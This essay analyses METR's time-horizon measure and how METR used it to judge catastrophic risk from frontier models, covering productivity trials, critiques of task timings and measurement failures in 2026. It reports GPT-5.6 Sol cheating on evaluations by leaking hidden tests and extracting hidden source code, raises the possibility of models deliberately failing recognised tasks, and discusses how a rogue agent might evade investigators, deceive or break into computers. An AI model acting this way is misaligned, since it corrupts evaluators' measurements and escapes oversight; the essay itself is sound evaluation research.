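METR's examples of day-long tasks were building an expert player for a new board game, repairing a language model with shuffled embeddings, and altering images slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. If an agent's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would fail about 32% of eight-hour tasks, which is consistent with METR's "more than 20%".

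Averages like these are weak evidence about any one task. Within three months of METR's report, Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, passed every attempt at the shuffled-embeddings task. Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model, so the result doesn't contradict a forecast about OpenAI, but METR had picked that task as an example of one that a stronger agent would often fail.

### A threshold set by judgment

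METR described 20 hours as "below what we consider necessary" for catastrophic risk from its two threat models. This is a judgment that METR couldn't have derived from data on harm, since no AI system at any horizon had caused either kind of catastrophe.

David Rein gave a higher figure in his interview with Filan, saying METR would be "a lot more concerned" at a horizon of 40 hours because companies might be able to delegate weeks of work to AI systems. He called this a rough heuristic and added that "we don't really know". Forty hours is only one doubling above METR's ceiling, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. The confidence interval around a single model's horizon usually extends at least that far.

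For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). They estimated how fast AI would progress if it achieved various hypothetical test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apparently drawing on this survey, says forecasters saw an 18% chance that six years' worth of progress would take only two if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

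The forecasters thought a threefold acceleration of progress was unlikely even with a horizon of one working month, which is about 167 hours, or eight times METR's 20-hour ceiling. That supports METR's view that a 20-hour horizon is too short to make researchers ten times faster, although progress and researchers' speed are not the same thing. But the 18 forecasters' opinions are also judgments, and METR introduced the survey by noting "significant disagreement" over how to interpret such test results.

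### When failed attempts cost little

METR projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. A model with that horizon and the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have about a 42% chance of success on a 20-hour task, compared with 16% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. (This arithmetic isn't METR's.) Whether 42% is reassuring depends on the consequences of a failure.

Suppose a company wants a program to run faster without changing its output. It can start several agents and keep the fastest version that passes its tests. If each attempt independently had a 42% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 80% with three attempts and 93% with five. Rein told Filan that running agents on METR's tasks was still much cheaper than paying people, so five attempts would often be affordable.

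Real attempts aren't independent. METR reports that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If the same held for the projected agent, it would complete at most about two thirds of such tasks, however many times it retried.

METR's composite agent gives another indication of how much selecting the best result can add. Its inflated horizon was nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A company with a reliable automatic check can select results in this way, so METR's first premise is weakest for the parts of AI research that software can score.

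It is much stronger where checking is slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Somebody has to evaluate the results of all five attempts at such a problem, and more than half may be wrong.

### How much worse agents do in real work

METR's second premise is that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities. It had found that agents improved fairly smoothly and rarely did as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so it treated the projected horizon as a rough upper bound on their real ability. Two of its examples were anecdotes about agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

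A randomised trial provides better evidence. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

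The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut. Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much AI speeds them up.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at the time, so a model can have a substantial horizon without speeding developers up. But the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew things about them that they hadn't written down. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might speed people up considerably on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Researchers at an AI company also know their own code well, so in that respect the trial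 is relevant to METR's question.

#### Code that passes tests but isn't finished

METR suspected that automatic scoring explained part of the contrast. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. METR first scored the agent's code with the maintainers' own tests, which the agent couldn't see. The success rate was 38%, give or take 19 percentage points, which is about what one would expect from a model with a one-hour horizon.

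METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that the project could accept none of them without substantial further work. Every submission had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests, poor documentation or code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that the four passing submissions would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

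The sample was very small. No successes in 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, and the LessWrong version of *METR Research Update* was posted with a caveat against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. METR also used a basic agent and chose projects with unusually high standards. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because most of the faults were of types the automatic tests didn't check.

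The gap may not last. METR saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and thought these skills might be improving as fast as the others, but from a lower starting point. If so, a later model would produce the finished work that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't. One of the trial's participants wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. METR cited it after four months, in its November report, but acknowledged that newer agents might be much more useful.

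#### The second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
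| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, since the trial missed the people and tasks that gained most.

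Taken at face value, the results are far below the tenfold speed-up that METR had in mind as a danger, which would mean that work takes 90% less time. The most favourable end of the returning developers' interval is 38% less time, or a 1.6-fold speed-up. Because of the missing tasks, it is impossible to say how much higher the true speed-up was.

#### Time savings at METR

In the same month, a METR researcher tried a method that needed fewer resources, analysing 5,305 records of seven METR staff working with Claude Code in January (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and the researcher divided that by the time staff spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

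A ratio of 13 is above METR's tenfold mark, but the researcher treats these figures as soft upper bounds. People give AI the tasks that suit it, and sometimes use it to make things they would not have made otherwise. The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, and mostly too high. Staff who estimated their own savings also gave lower numbers. Time spent on work without AI lowers the overall gain further. If someone spends four hours on coding that AI makes four times as fast and four hours in meetings, the day's output rises by a factor of only 2.5. With a ratio of 13, it would rise by a factor of 7.

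The person with the highest ratio usually ran more than two main agents at once, whereas the first trial assigned AI use task by task. The researcher thinks such trials may therefore underestimate how much AI can help people who work this way.

These records date from when the longest published horizons were around five to seven hours. If one person's upper bound was already 13, METR had less evidence than it might have wanted that a 20-hour agent would fall far short of a factor of ten.

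### Why a tenfold speed-up needs almost full automation

METR's third premise depends on how long people take to check an AI system's code. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and fully understanding the code probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. If checking takes exactly 10%, even an agent that never fails can make a person only ten times as fast. Any failure that a person has to repair reduces that speedup.

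A simple calculation, which isn't METR's, connects this to the horizon. Let *c* be the time a person spends checking a piece of work, as a share of the time needed to do it by hand, and let *p* be the agent's chance of success. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, then

speed-up = 1/(*c* + 1 − *p*)

The table uses an agent with a 20-hour horizon and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope.

| Length of each task | Chance of success | Speed-up if checking takes 2% | 10% | 33% |
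|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 10.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 hours | 68% | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 hours | 50% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The agent reaches a factor of ten only on short tasks that take almost no time to check. The 33% column corresponds to METR's estimate of how long it would take to fix Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing code. The calculation is crude because it assumes that people can hand over all of their work and that failed attempts are useless. It leaves out retries, which would raise the figures for work that software can check. METR's later corrections to the 80% horizon would also somewhat raise the agent's estimated reliability on the shorter tasks.

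The evidence for the 10% figure is indirect. Developers in the first trial spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and still wrote code themselves, so reviewing a project written entirely by AI would presumably have taken longer. The trial took place in early 2025, and better agents should leave less to correct.

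A company could also decide not to check the AI's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes developers who give instructions to coding agents without supervising them. METR's premise is about careful work, and a company in a race might accept more errors in exchange for speed. But the same paper warns that AI systems may produce research that is harder for people to understand, with errors that are harder to notice. For a company that does check, review could take longer as the systems improve.

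### Why the horizon doesn't convert into a speed-up

In a January 2026 note published by METR, one of the horizon paper's main authors argues that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. The agent may need half as many human interventions, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

To convert a horizon into a research speed-up, he would measure how people spend their time on a task of a given length with an agent of a given horizon. This includes writing prompts, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code by hand. He would need detailed records, such as screen recordings, for many combinations of task length and horizon.

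Becker and colleagues collected that kind of data for one combination of task length and AI horizon. They labelled 143 hours of recordings, mostly in steps of about ten seconds, of people doing roughly two-hour tasks with AI systems that had horizons of about an hour. One data point can't show how the speed-up changes as the horizon grows. The second trial should have provided data on newer models, but developers' reluctance to work without AI spoiled the comparison. METR planned questionnaires, studies of usage data, and shorter, more intensive experiments, and it surveyed technical staff in 2026.

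According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the most informative data on AI's role in AI research are internal to AI companies, such as productivity figures and records of code changes. The paper adds that faster work doesn't guarantee faster progress, because companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. METR defines its threat partly by how much faster researchers work, so it could observe a tenfold speed-up without the rapid intelligence explosion that would make it dangerous.

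Rein told Filan that the first trial had made him less confident in any threshold of a week or a few weeks. He wondered whether people's ability to specify tasks clearly might become the bottleneck, or whether automatic scoring had made models look better than they were. Both possibilities suggest that a given horizon is less dangerous than it appears, but they also leave it unknown at what horizon the danger begins.

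### Reliability against opponents

For rogue replication, METR relied on the point that a rogue agent would need to evade police and fraud investigators reliably. Unlike a company trying to speed up a program, the agent can't always discard a failed attempt and start again, because the failure may expose it.

Suppose an agent's plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time would succeed about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's does, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes.

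That last figure is very uncertain, because METR's suite can't measure such high reliability. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. TH1 had 170 tasks across all lengths.

Copying also weakens the argument for requiring reliability, because a system that can run many copies doesn't need every copy to survive. If 20 copies each had an independent 10% chance of establishing themselves, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and investigators who catch one learn what to look for in the others. METR's demand for reliability is therefore reasonable when opponents are alert, but reliability isn't strictly necessary.

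METR was more confident about rogue replication than about research automation, although its evidence on replication was less direct. The productivity trials and the scoring comparison covered only software work in which nobody was trying to stop the agent. METR extrapolated from these results, and from anecdotes like the vending machine, to fraud, evasion and long-term survival.

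## What a single suite of software tasks can and cannot support

METR's low-risk claim about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depends on the time horizon being an upper limit on what OpenAI's agents could do in practice. Most published criticism of the horizon is aimed at forecasts that AI systems will soon do months of human work, and most of it argues that the horizon overstates what AI can do. If the critics are right, those forecasts are too bold, but METR's low-risk claim is more secure than METR thought. The claim is in doubt if the measured horizon is too low, or if it misses an ability that the danger requires.

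### Errors that could go either way

During 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five, but TH1 had few tasks of that length. A critic on the LessWrong forum counted 14 rated at between one and four hours. TH1 had another 14 rated at eight hours or more. If a model passes seven of 14 unrelated tasks in a given length range, its true success rate in that range could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

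The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed roughly 60% of the tasks rated at one to two hours, even though METR put its 50% horizon at just under an hour. The model had failed every task rated at two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. There were only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had been wary of training its models in that field. Bad luck could also explain the failures. A model that can do 30% of all tasks of that length would fail all six in a random set about one time in eight.

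A shortage of tasks can therefore make the estimated horizon too short or too long. An estimate that is too short would undermine a claim of low risk, so METR looks at the upper end of the confidence interval. This works as long as the upper end stays well below the level METR worries about.

METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It also argues that noise in the measurements of individual models has little effect on the long-run trend. In its post on the measure's limitations, METR says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope of the trend is similar either way.

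The argument about the trend defends long-range forecasts better than it defends release judgments. An author of the horizon paper ranked its claims by confidence in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who had written one of the tasks. The author was most confident that horizons on METR's tasks grow exponentially, and progressively less confident about the doubling time, the exact horizons, and how far any of this carries over to real software work. A forecast for 2030 depends mainly on the first two claims, while METR's November verdict depended on the horizon of one model and what that horizon meant for real work, about which the author was least confident.

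#### What the hours add to a plain score

The same LessWrong critic doubted that the horizon adds much to a plain percentage of tasks passed. The critic recovered almost the same exponential trend from each model's overall success rate, ignoring which tasks it had passed and assuming one slope for all models.

METR's own work supports this. In July 2025, METR studied other benchmarks, often with only overall scores available, so it devised a way to estimate a horizon from the overall score, the task lengths and an assumed slope. On METR's own suite, the estimates were usually within 25% of the full calculation and always within a factor of two. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI system an ability score that isn't in units of time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons.

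So the human times do little to rank the models, but they provide the unit that METR's low-risk claim needs. Nobody knows whether passing 70% of METR's tasks is dangerous, whereas people have some idea of what 20 hours of skilled work can achieve. The claim therefore depends on the hours meaning what they appear to mean.

### Reasons to think the horizon is too high

#### Training for the test

The paper that introduced HCAST, the largest of METR's task collections, briefly describes every task. The LessWrong critic noticed that most of the 1.5- to 3.5-hour tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, and that a developer could generate or buy similar tasks for practice. Training on these would raise the horizon faster than general ability. The critic didn't accuse anyone of training models to raise METR's measure. Developers have their own reasons to train these skills, and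 OpenAI had said openly that it was targeting them in its Codex models.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique in Gary Marcus's newsletter, similarly suggested that developers had probably added a lot of training data aimed at software benchmarks, and that results might be quite different in fields where such data are harder to produce and check.

METR largely accepts this. In its limitations post, it points out that developers can turn any task a program can score into a training exercise. To write scorable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would have to make them more realistic than the developers' own exercises, and it says this is hard to do.

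A model may also have seen the actual solutions. In his January 2026 essay *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST families in TH1. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks whose solutions weren't public. These counts don't show how many solutions any model had memorised.

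The HCAST contributor tested whether exposure to the tasks mattered by repeating METR's analysis with only the fully private ones. At first, this pushed the predicted arrival of a one-month horizon back to 2039. METR researchers suspected that most of the delay came from also dropping SWAA, the very short tasks that METR needs for measuring older models, and the contributor confirmed this. With those tasks restored, the delay shrank to half a year on the full trend and two years on the trend since GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that exposure to the tasks has made recent progress look faster than it was. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were left in the original test, and one METR researcher calculated that the error bars on the trend were about seven times as wide as in the paper.

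All of these effects lengthen the horizon, so they don't undermine a claim that risk is low. They may also steepen the growth trend, since newer models have had more opportunity to encounter the tasks, and a steeper trend makes METR's projection more cautious. The contributor thought the biases consistently made METR's results scarier, so readers could treat the results as an upper bound, as METR did in November.

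#### The people METR timed

Witkin mainly objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR recruited its testers mostly through its employees' professional contacts. Across all of HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, and Witkin estimates that this left about three successful timings for each task in TH1. METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest person on a task. Witkin argues that because most people could not expect the speed bonus, they earned more by working slowly.

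The pay scheme also encouraged people to abandon hard tasks, and METR leaves those attempts out, which weakens the argument about pay. Witkin's better evidence comes from METR itself, whose contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to repair METR's code. If the same ratio applied, METR's 20-hour ceiling would represent only one to four hours of work by someone who knows the project.

METR did not comment for the essay. In its limitations post, published the same month, METR accepts that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than its testers. It defends its choice of testers as reasonable and says consistency mattered most. METR also says on its page of current measurements that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

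Witkin doesn't accept that consistency solves the problem, because he thinks specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Nobody can do a one-minute task in much less than a minute. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower, and the horizon would have grown more slowly than METR reports. He has no timings by specialists to test this, but if he is right, both METR's starting point and its projection for April 2026 were too high.

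He concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger people. That goes further than his evidence, nearly all of which suggests that the horizon is too long. If he were right, the benchmark couldn't support METR's claim that the risk is low either.

The HCAST contributor trusted the timed tasks more than the ones whose lengths METR had estimated. Nobody had completed the contributor's own task under timed conditions, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a test player the contributor had hired. Both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor says they were both honest but worries about the incentive. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

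Errors in the task times could distort the trend. The tasks with estimated times tend to be the hardest, and the payment scheme gave people a reason to overstate how long those tasks take. The times for the other tasks may be slightly too short, because METR counts only successful attempts and mostly stopped people at eight hours. Together, the two biases would exaggerate the difference in length between easier and harder tasks, making progress look faster than it is.

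However, the trend hardly changed when the contributor removed the tasks with estimated lengths, possibly because the models of early 2025 failed nearly all of them. The contributor warned that this might not be true of later agents. It probably isn't true now, since METR estimated rather than measured the lengths of most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, and the strongest models pass many long tasks. Still, overstated lengths make a model look too capable, so this error too makes a low-risk claim more cautious.

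#### Tasks that are tidier than real work

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones:

- A program scores the result, so tasks have less room for open-ended answers and value judgments.
- No other autonomous agents are involved, whether as partners or as rivals.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- Little changes in the environment unless the agent changes it.

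METR turned these and other differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task on them. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. No model it tested passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result.

Kwa and colleagues answer that progress was similarly fast on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. This supports the growth trend, but it also means the headline horizon was longer than the horizon for messy work throughout the period. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used that gap as an argument for low risk.

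The gap supports METR's conclusion only while it lasts. METR judges what a 20-hour agent could do partly by how earlier agents performed in real use. If a later agent handles messy work better at the same horizon, METR will underestimate it. Some weaknesses have already quickly become less common. Kwa and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked in 12 of 31 failed attempts. They found the same problem in only two of 32 failures by o1, released about a year later. The agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to search for the information they needed.

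### Ways the horizon could be too low

Few critics argue that METR underrates AI, although that error would matter most for a claim that risk is low. Kwa and colleagues themselves raise one such argument, which is that METR probably rates some long tasks as shorter than they are because it ignores people's failed attempts.

The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with METR's human testers more directly. METR calculates a model's horizon without considering how often people succeed at tasks of the same length. The post instead uses the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. By that measure, Claude had roughly caught up with METR's testers, so the post gives it a horizon of more than 800,000 years.

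The author doesn't take that as proof that Claude matches skilled engineers, because METR's testers had weak incentives. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes. The estimated date at which models reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026. The comparison is too fragile to support a number, but it is a useful warning that an agent that fails half of METR's five-hour tasks isn't necessarily worse at them than the people METR timed.

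#### Task lengths beyond the suite

The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI systems could also change on tasks longer than those METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. They see no reason to assume that it will rise steadily beyond the suite's 30-hour limit. It might level off again or rise more steeply.

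If difficulty levelled off for tasks longer than a day, a model with a 20-hour horizon could reach one of several weeks with little further improvement. METR's ceiling would then be much closer to dangerous levels than it appears when measured in hours. METR can't rule this out with its present tasks, and measuring today's models more precisely wouldn't help.

#### Holding back

Public information about the tasks could also help someone lower a model's measured time horizon. A model that recognises a METR task might deliberately fail it, and a developer that wanted a favourable risk verdict could suppress the skills that METR tests. The critics offer no evidence that either has happened. Training for the test makes a model look more capable than it is, so a low-risk claim can still hold, but a developer that hid its model's abilities would invalidate the claim. METR's checks for hidden abilities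 depend partly on the developer's own unverified assurances.

### Abilities the suite hardly tests

METR doesn't claim that a two-hour horizon covers everything a person can do in two hours. Its July 2025 study applied the horizon to nine existing benchmarks, some of them far from software:

| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
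| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | METR could not calculate one | – |

The time horizon for mathematics was close to the one for software, so METR's software result isn't a fluke. The figure for computer use is less certain because it comes from two benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, for which METR had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to the OSWorld paper, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures, so better tools might close much of the gap with software, although this may not explain the poor results on WebArena. Physical work can be harder still. In its limitations post, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

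Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* uses OSWorld to show why AI systems with a one-hour horizon had not automated all the short tasks in the economy. People completed about 73% of the OSWorld tasks, typically in under two minutes, while the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40%. The essay also describes how AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. A horizon measured on software can therefore be far too high for some abilities and far too low for others.

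#### When longer doesn't mean harder

For some kinds of work, a horizon in hours may not make sense. METR found that questions about longer videos were barely harder for models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video doesn't take many more steps.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is a more awkward case. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. According to METR's limitations post, the reason is still unclear. Either price is a poor guide to hours, or the link between length and difficulty is weaker in ordinary software work than on METR's tasks.

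*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of other kinds of work. It had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers do. People with experience in each job then judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits, and they said yes in 60% of cases.

Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A task ten times as long had about 24% lower odds of success, whereas the odds fall by about 85% on METR's curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. (Both percentages and the horizon below are calculated here from the published slopes.) In about half the job families, length made no statistically significant difference. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between length and success doesn't carry over from one field of work to another.

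Reading these results the way METR reads its own curve would give the average of the 41 models a 50% horizon of about 100 hours. Many of those models were older or smaller than the best ones of 2025, so it would be absurd to conclude that they had reached five times METR's 20-hour ceiling. That ceiling is meaningful only for tasks like METR's.

The study doesn't show that METR's steep curve is wrong for software. The models wrote a single response to each task instead of acting over many steps. Workers estimated the task lengths, and errors in their estimates would flatten the curve. The study also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model was likely to save time.

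Few other suites could help answer this question. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, checked about fifteen well-known benchmarks for AI agents. Only one, a set of questions called GAIA, had a clear human completion time for each level of difficulty.

#### What this means for rogue replication

The skills missing from METR's suite matter more for rogue replication than for AI research automation. METR's tasks resemble much of the engineering in AI research, but not the work of deciding what to study. For research automation, therefore, most of the objections are reasons to think the horizon overstates the danger.

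To replicate on its own, an agent would have to get money and computers, deal with people and companies, and keep going while investigators tried to stop it. METR's cybersecurity tasks cover part of this. But Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones, and three of these (no other agents, little punishment for mistakes, an environment that doesn't change) are the opposite of what such an agent would face. The closest match in TH1 was a set of five tasks that involve writing code to withstand an adversary.

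METR treated its projected horizon as a rough upper bound on real ability, including the ability to replicate. That is reasonable if agents are weaker at the skills the suite doesn't test than at software, and if replication needs all of those skills. With a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use, an agent at the 20-hour ceiling would have a 50% chance of completing computer-use tasks that take people only 12 to 30 minutes. An agent that had to open accounts and order servers by clicking through websites would often fail.

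An agent might avoid its weak skills, though. It could rent servers with text commands instead of a mouse, hire a person for whatever it couldn't do, or break into computers instead of paying for them. Its chances of success would then depend on its strongest skills, and METR's suite doesn't measure how well it can bargain, deceive or recruit. METR left persuasion out of the November report. The results of Mertens and colleagues give some reason to think that models handle written work better than a software horizon suggests, but those results come from judging single responses, which is very different from watching an agent deal with a suspicious bank.

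Agents may get better at the kinds of tasks they now do poorly. METR found that they were improving at computer use about as fast as at software tasks, but were roughly two years behind. It had too few benchmarks on which agents have short time horizons to tell whether such skills generally catch up or stall.

The objection that METR's tasks are too tidy doesn't weaken its claim about rogue replication, because the claim still holds if agents do everything worse outside the suite. The objection that the tasks leave out essential skills could weaken it. If agents are better at some of what the suite doesn't test, the horizon isn't an upper bound, and METR would have to test those skills directly.

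## When the suite can no longer measure the model

METR's argument that a model poses low risk depends on an upper limit for the model's time horizon. METR can get that limit from its task suite only if the model fails enough of the longest tasks. In the first half of 2026, the strongest models passed too many of them, so METR had to base its risk judgments on other evidence.

### Mythos Preview at the edge of the scale

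The problem was already visible in February, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein warned on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR few failures from which to set an upper bound.

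In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, which is too few to measure a success rate well. A model with exactly a 50% chance on each of the five would pass four or five about 19% of the time, and one or none just as often.

The bootstrap has the same difficulty. If a model fails two of the five tasks, each in its own family, about one resample in eight leaves out both failures.

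An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is enough to show that AI is improving quickly. But the upper end of the interval, 55 hours, is nearly three times the 20-hour ceiling in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and above the 40 hours at which Rein had said METR would be a lot more concerned. METR couldn't have repeated its November argument for Mythos Preview, though this doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

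METR added no models to its page of measurements between 8 May and early September. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes a figure for a public model once it has one it is confident in, so a missing figure doesn't necessarily mean the model was too strong to measure.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

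When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before OpenAI released it, cheating made the shortage of long tasks much worse. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

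METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Drop from the data | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | – |

Sol's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. Counting cheating as success had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by a factor of only 1.4. Sol's three figures also have very different implications for risk. The first is below METR's 20-hour ceiling, the second is well above Rein's 40 hours, and the third is longer than a working month.

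METR found that dropping the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several informative long tasks. METR normally runs each task about six times, and if the agent cheats every time, the task disappears from the calculation. Nobody knows whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly, so dropping the attempts would be fair if it cheated at random.

Suppose a suite has ten long tasks, and a model passes three and fails two without cheating, then cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR drops the five tasks where the model cheated, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. That figure rests on half as many tasks, and they aren't representative. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the dropped tasks are mostly ones it would have failed, so 60% is too high.

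With so few long tasks left, almost nothing limits how slowly the fitted curve can fall. The upper end of the interval could therefore reach 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, even though the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum either. It is too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, but any cheating that METR missed counts as success and raises the figure. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task instructions affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed Sol's horizon even if its abilities were the same. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

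### What METR relied on instead

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It also judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together persuaded it that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

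This conclusion is narrower than November's. In November, METR judged both a tenfold speed-up of researchers and rogue replication unlikely for any on-trend OpenAI model over six months. In June, it ruled out only the full automation of research, and only by Sol. AI could speed up research a great deal without automating all of it, and METR had criticised Anthropic a month earlier for overlooking this possibility.

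#### Whether a trend can show that a model is on trend

In November, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that the result was on trend. In June it had no usable measurement, so it used the trend as one of its assumptions. The trend is a good guide to what the next model will probably be like, but METR can't use it to tell whether the June model is an exception.

The trend also can't show which of the three horizons is right. GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes in March 2026. If horizons double every four months, OpenAI would reach about 10 or 11 hours by late June, close to Sol's standard figure of 11.3 hours. But anyone who chooses that figure because it fits the trend can't then use it as evidence that Sol is on trend.

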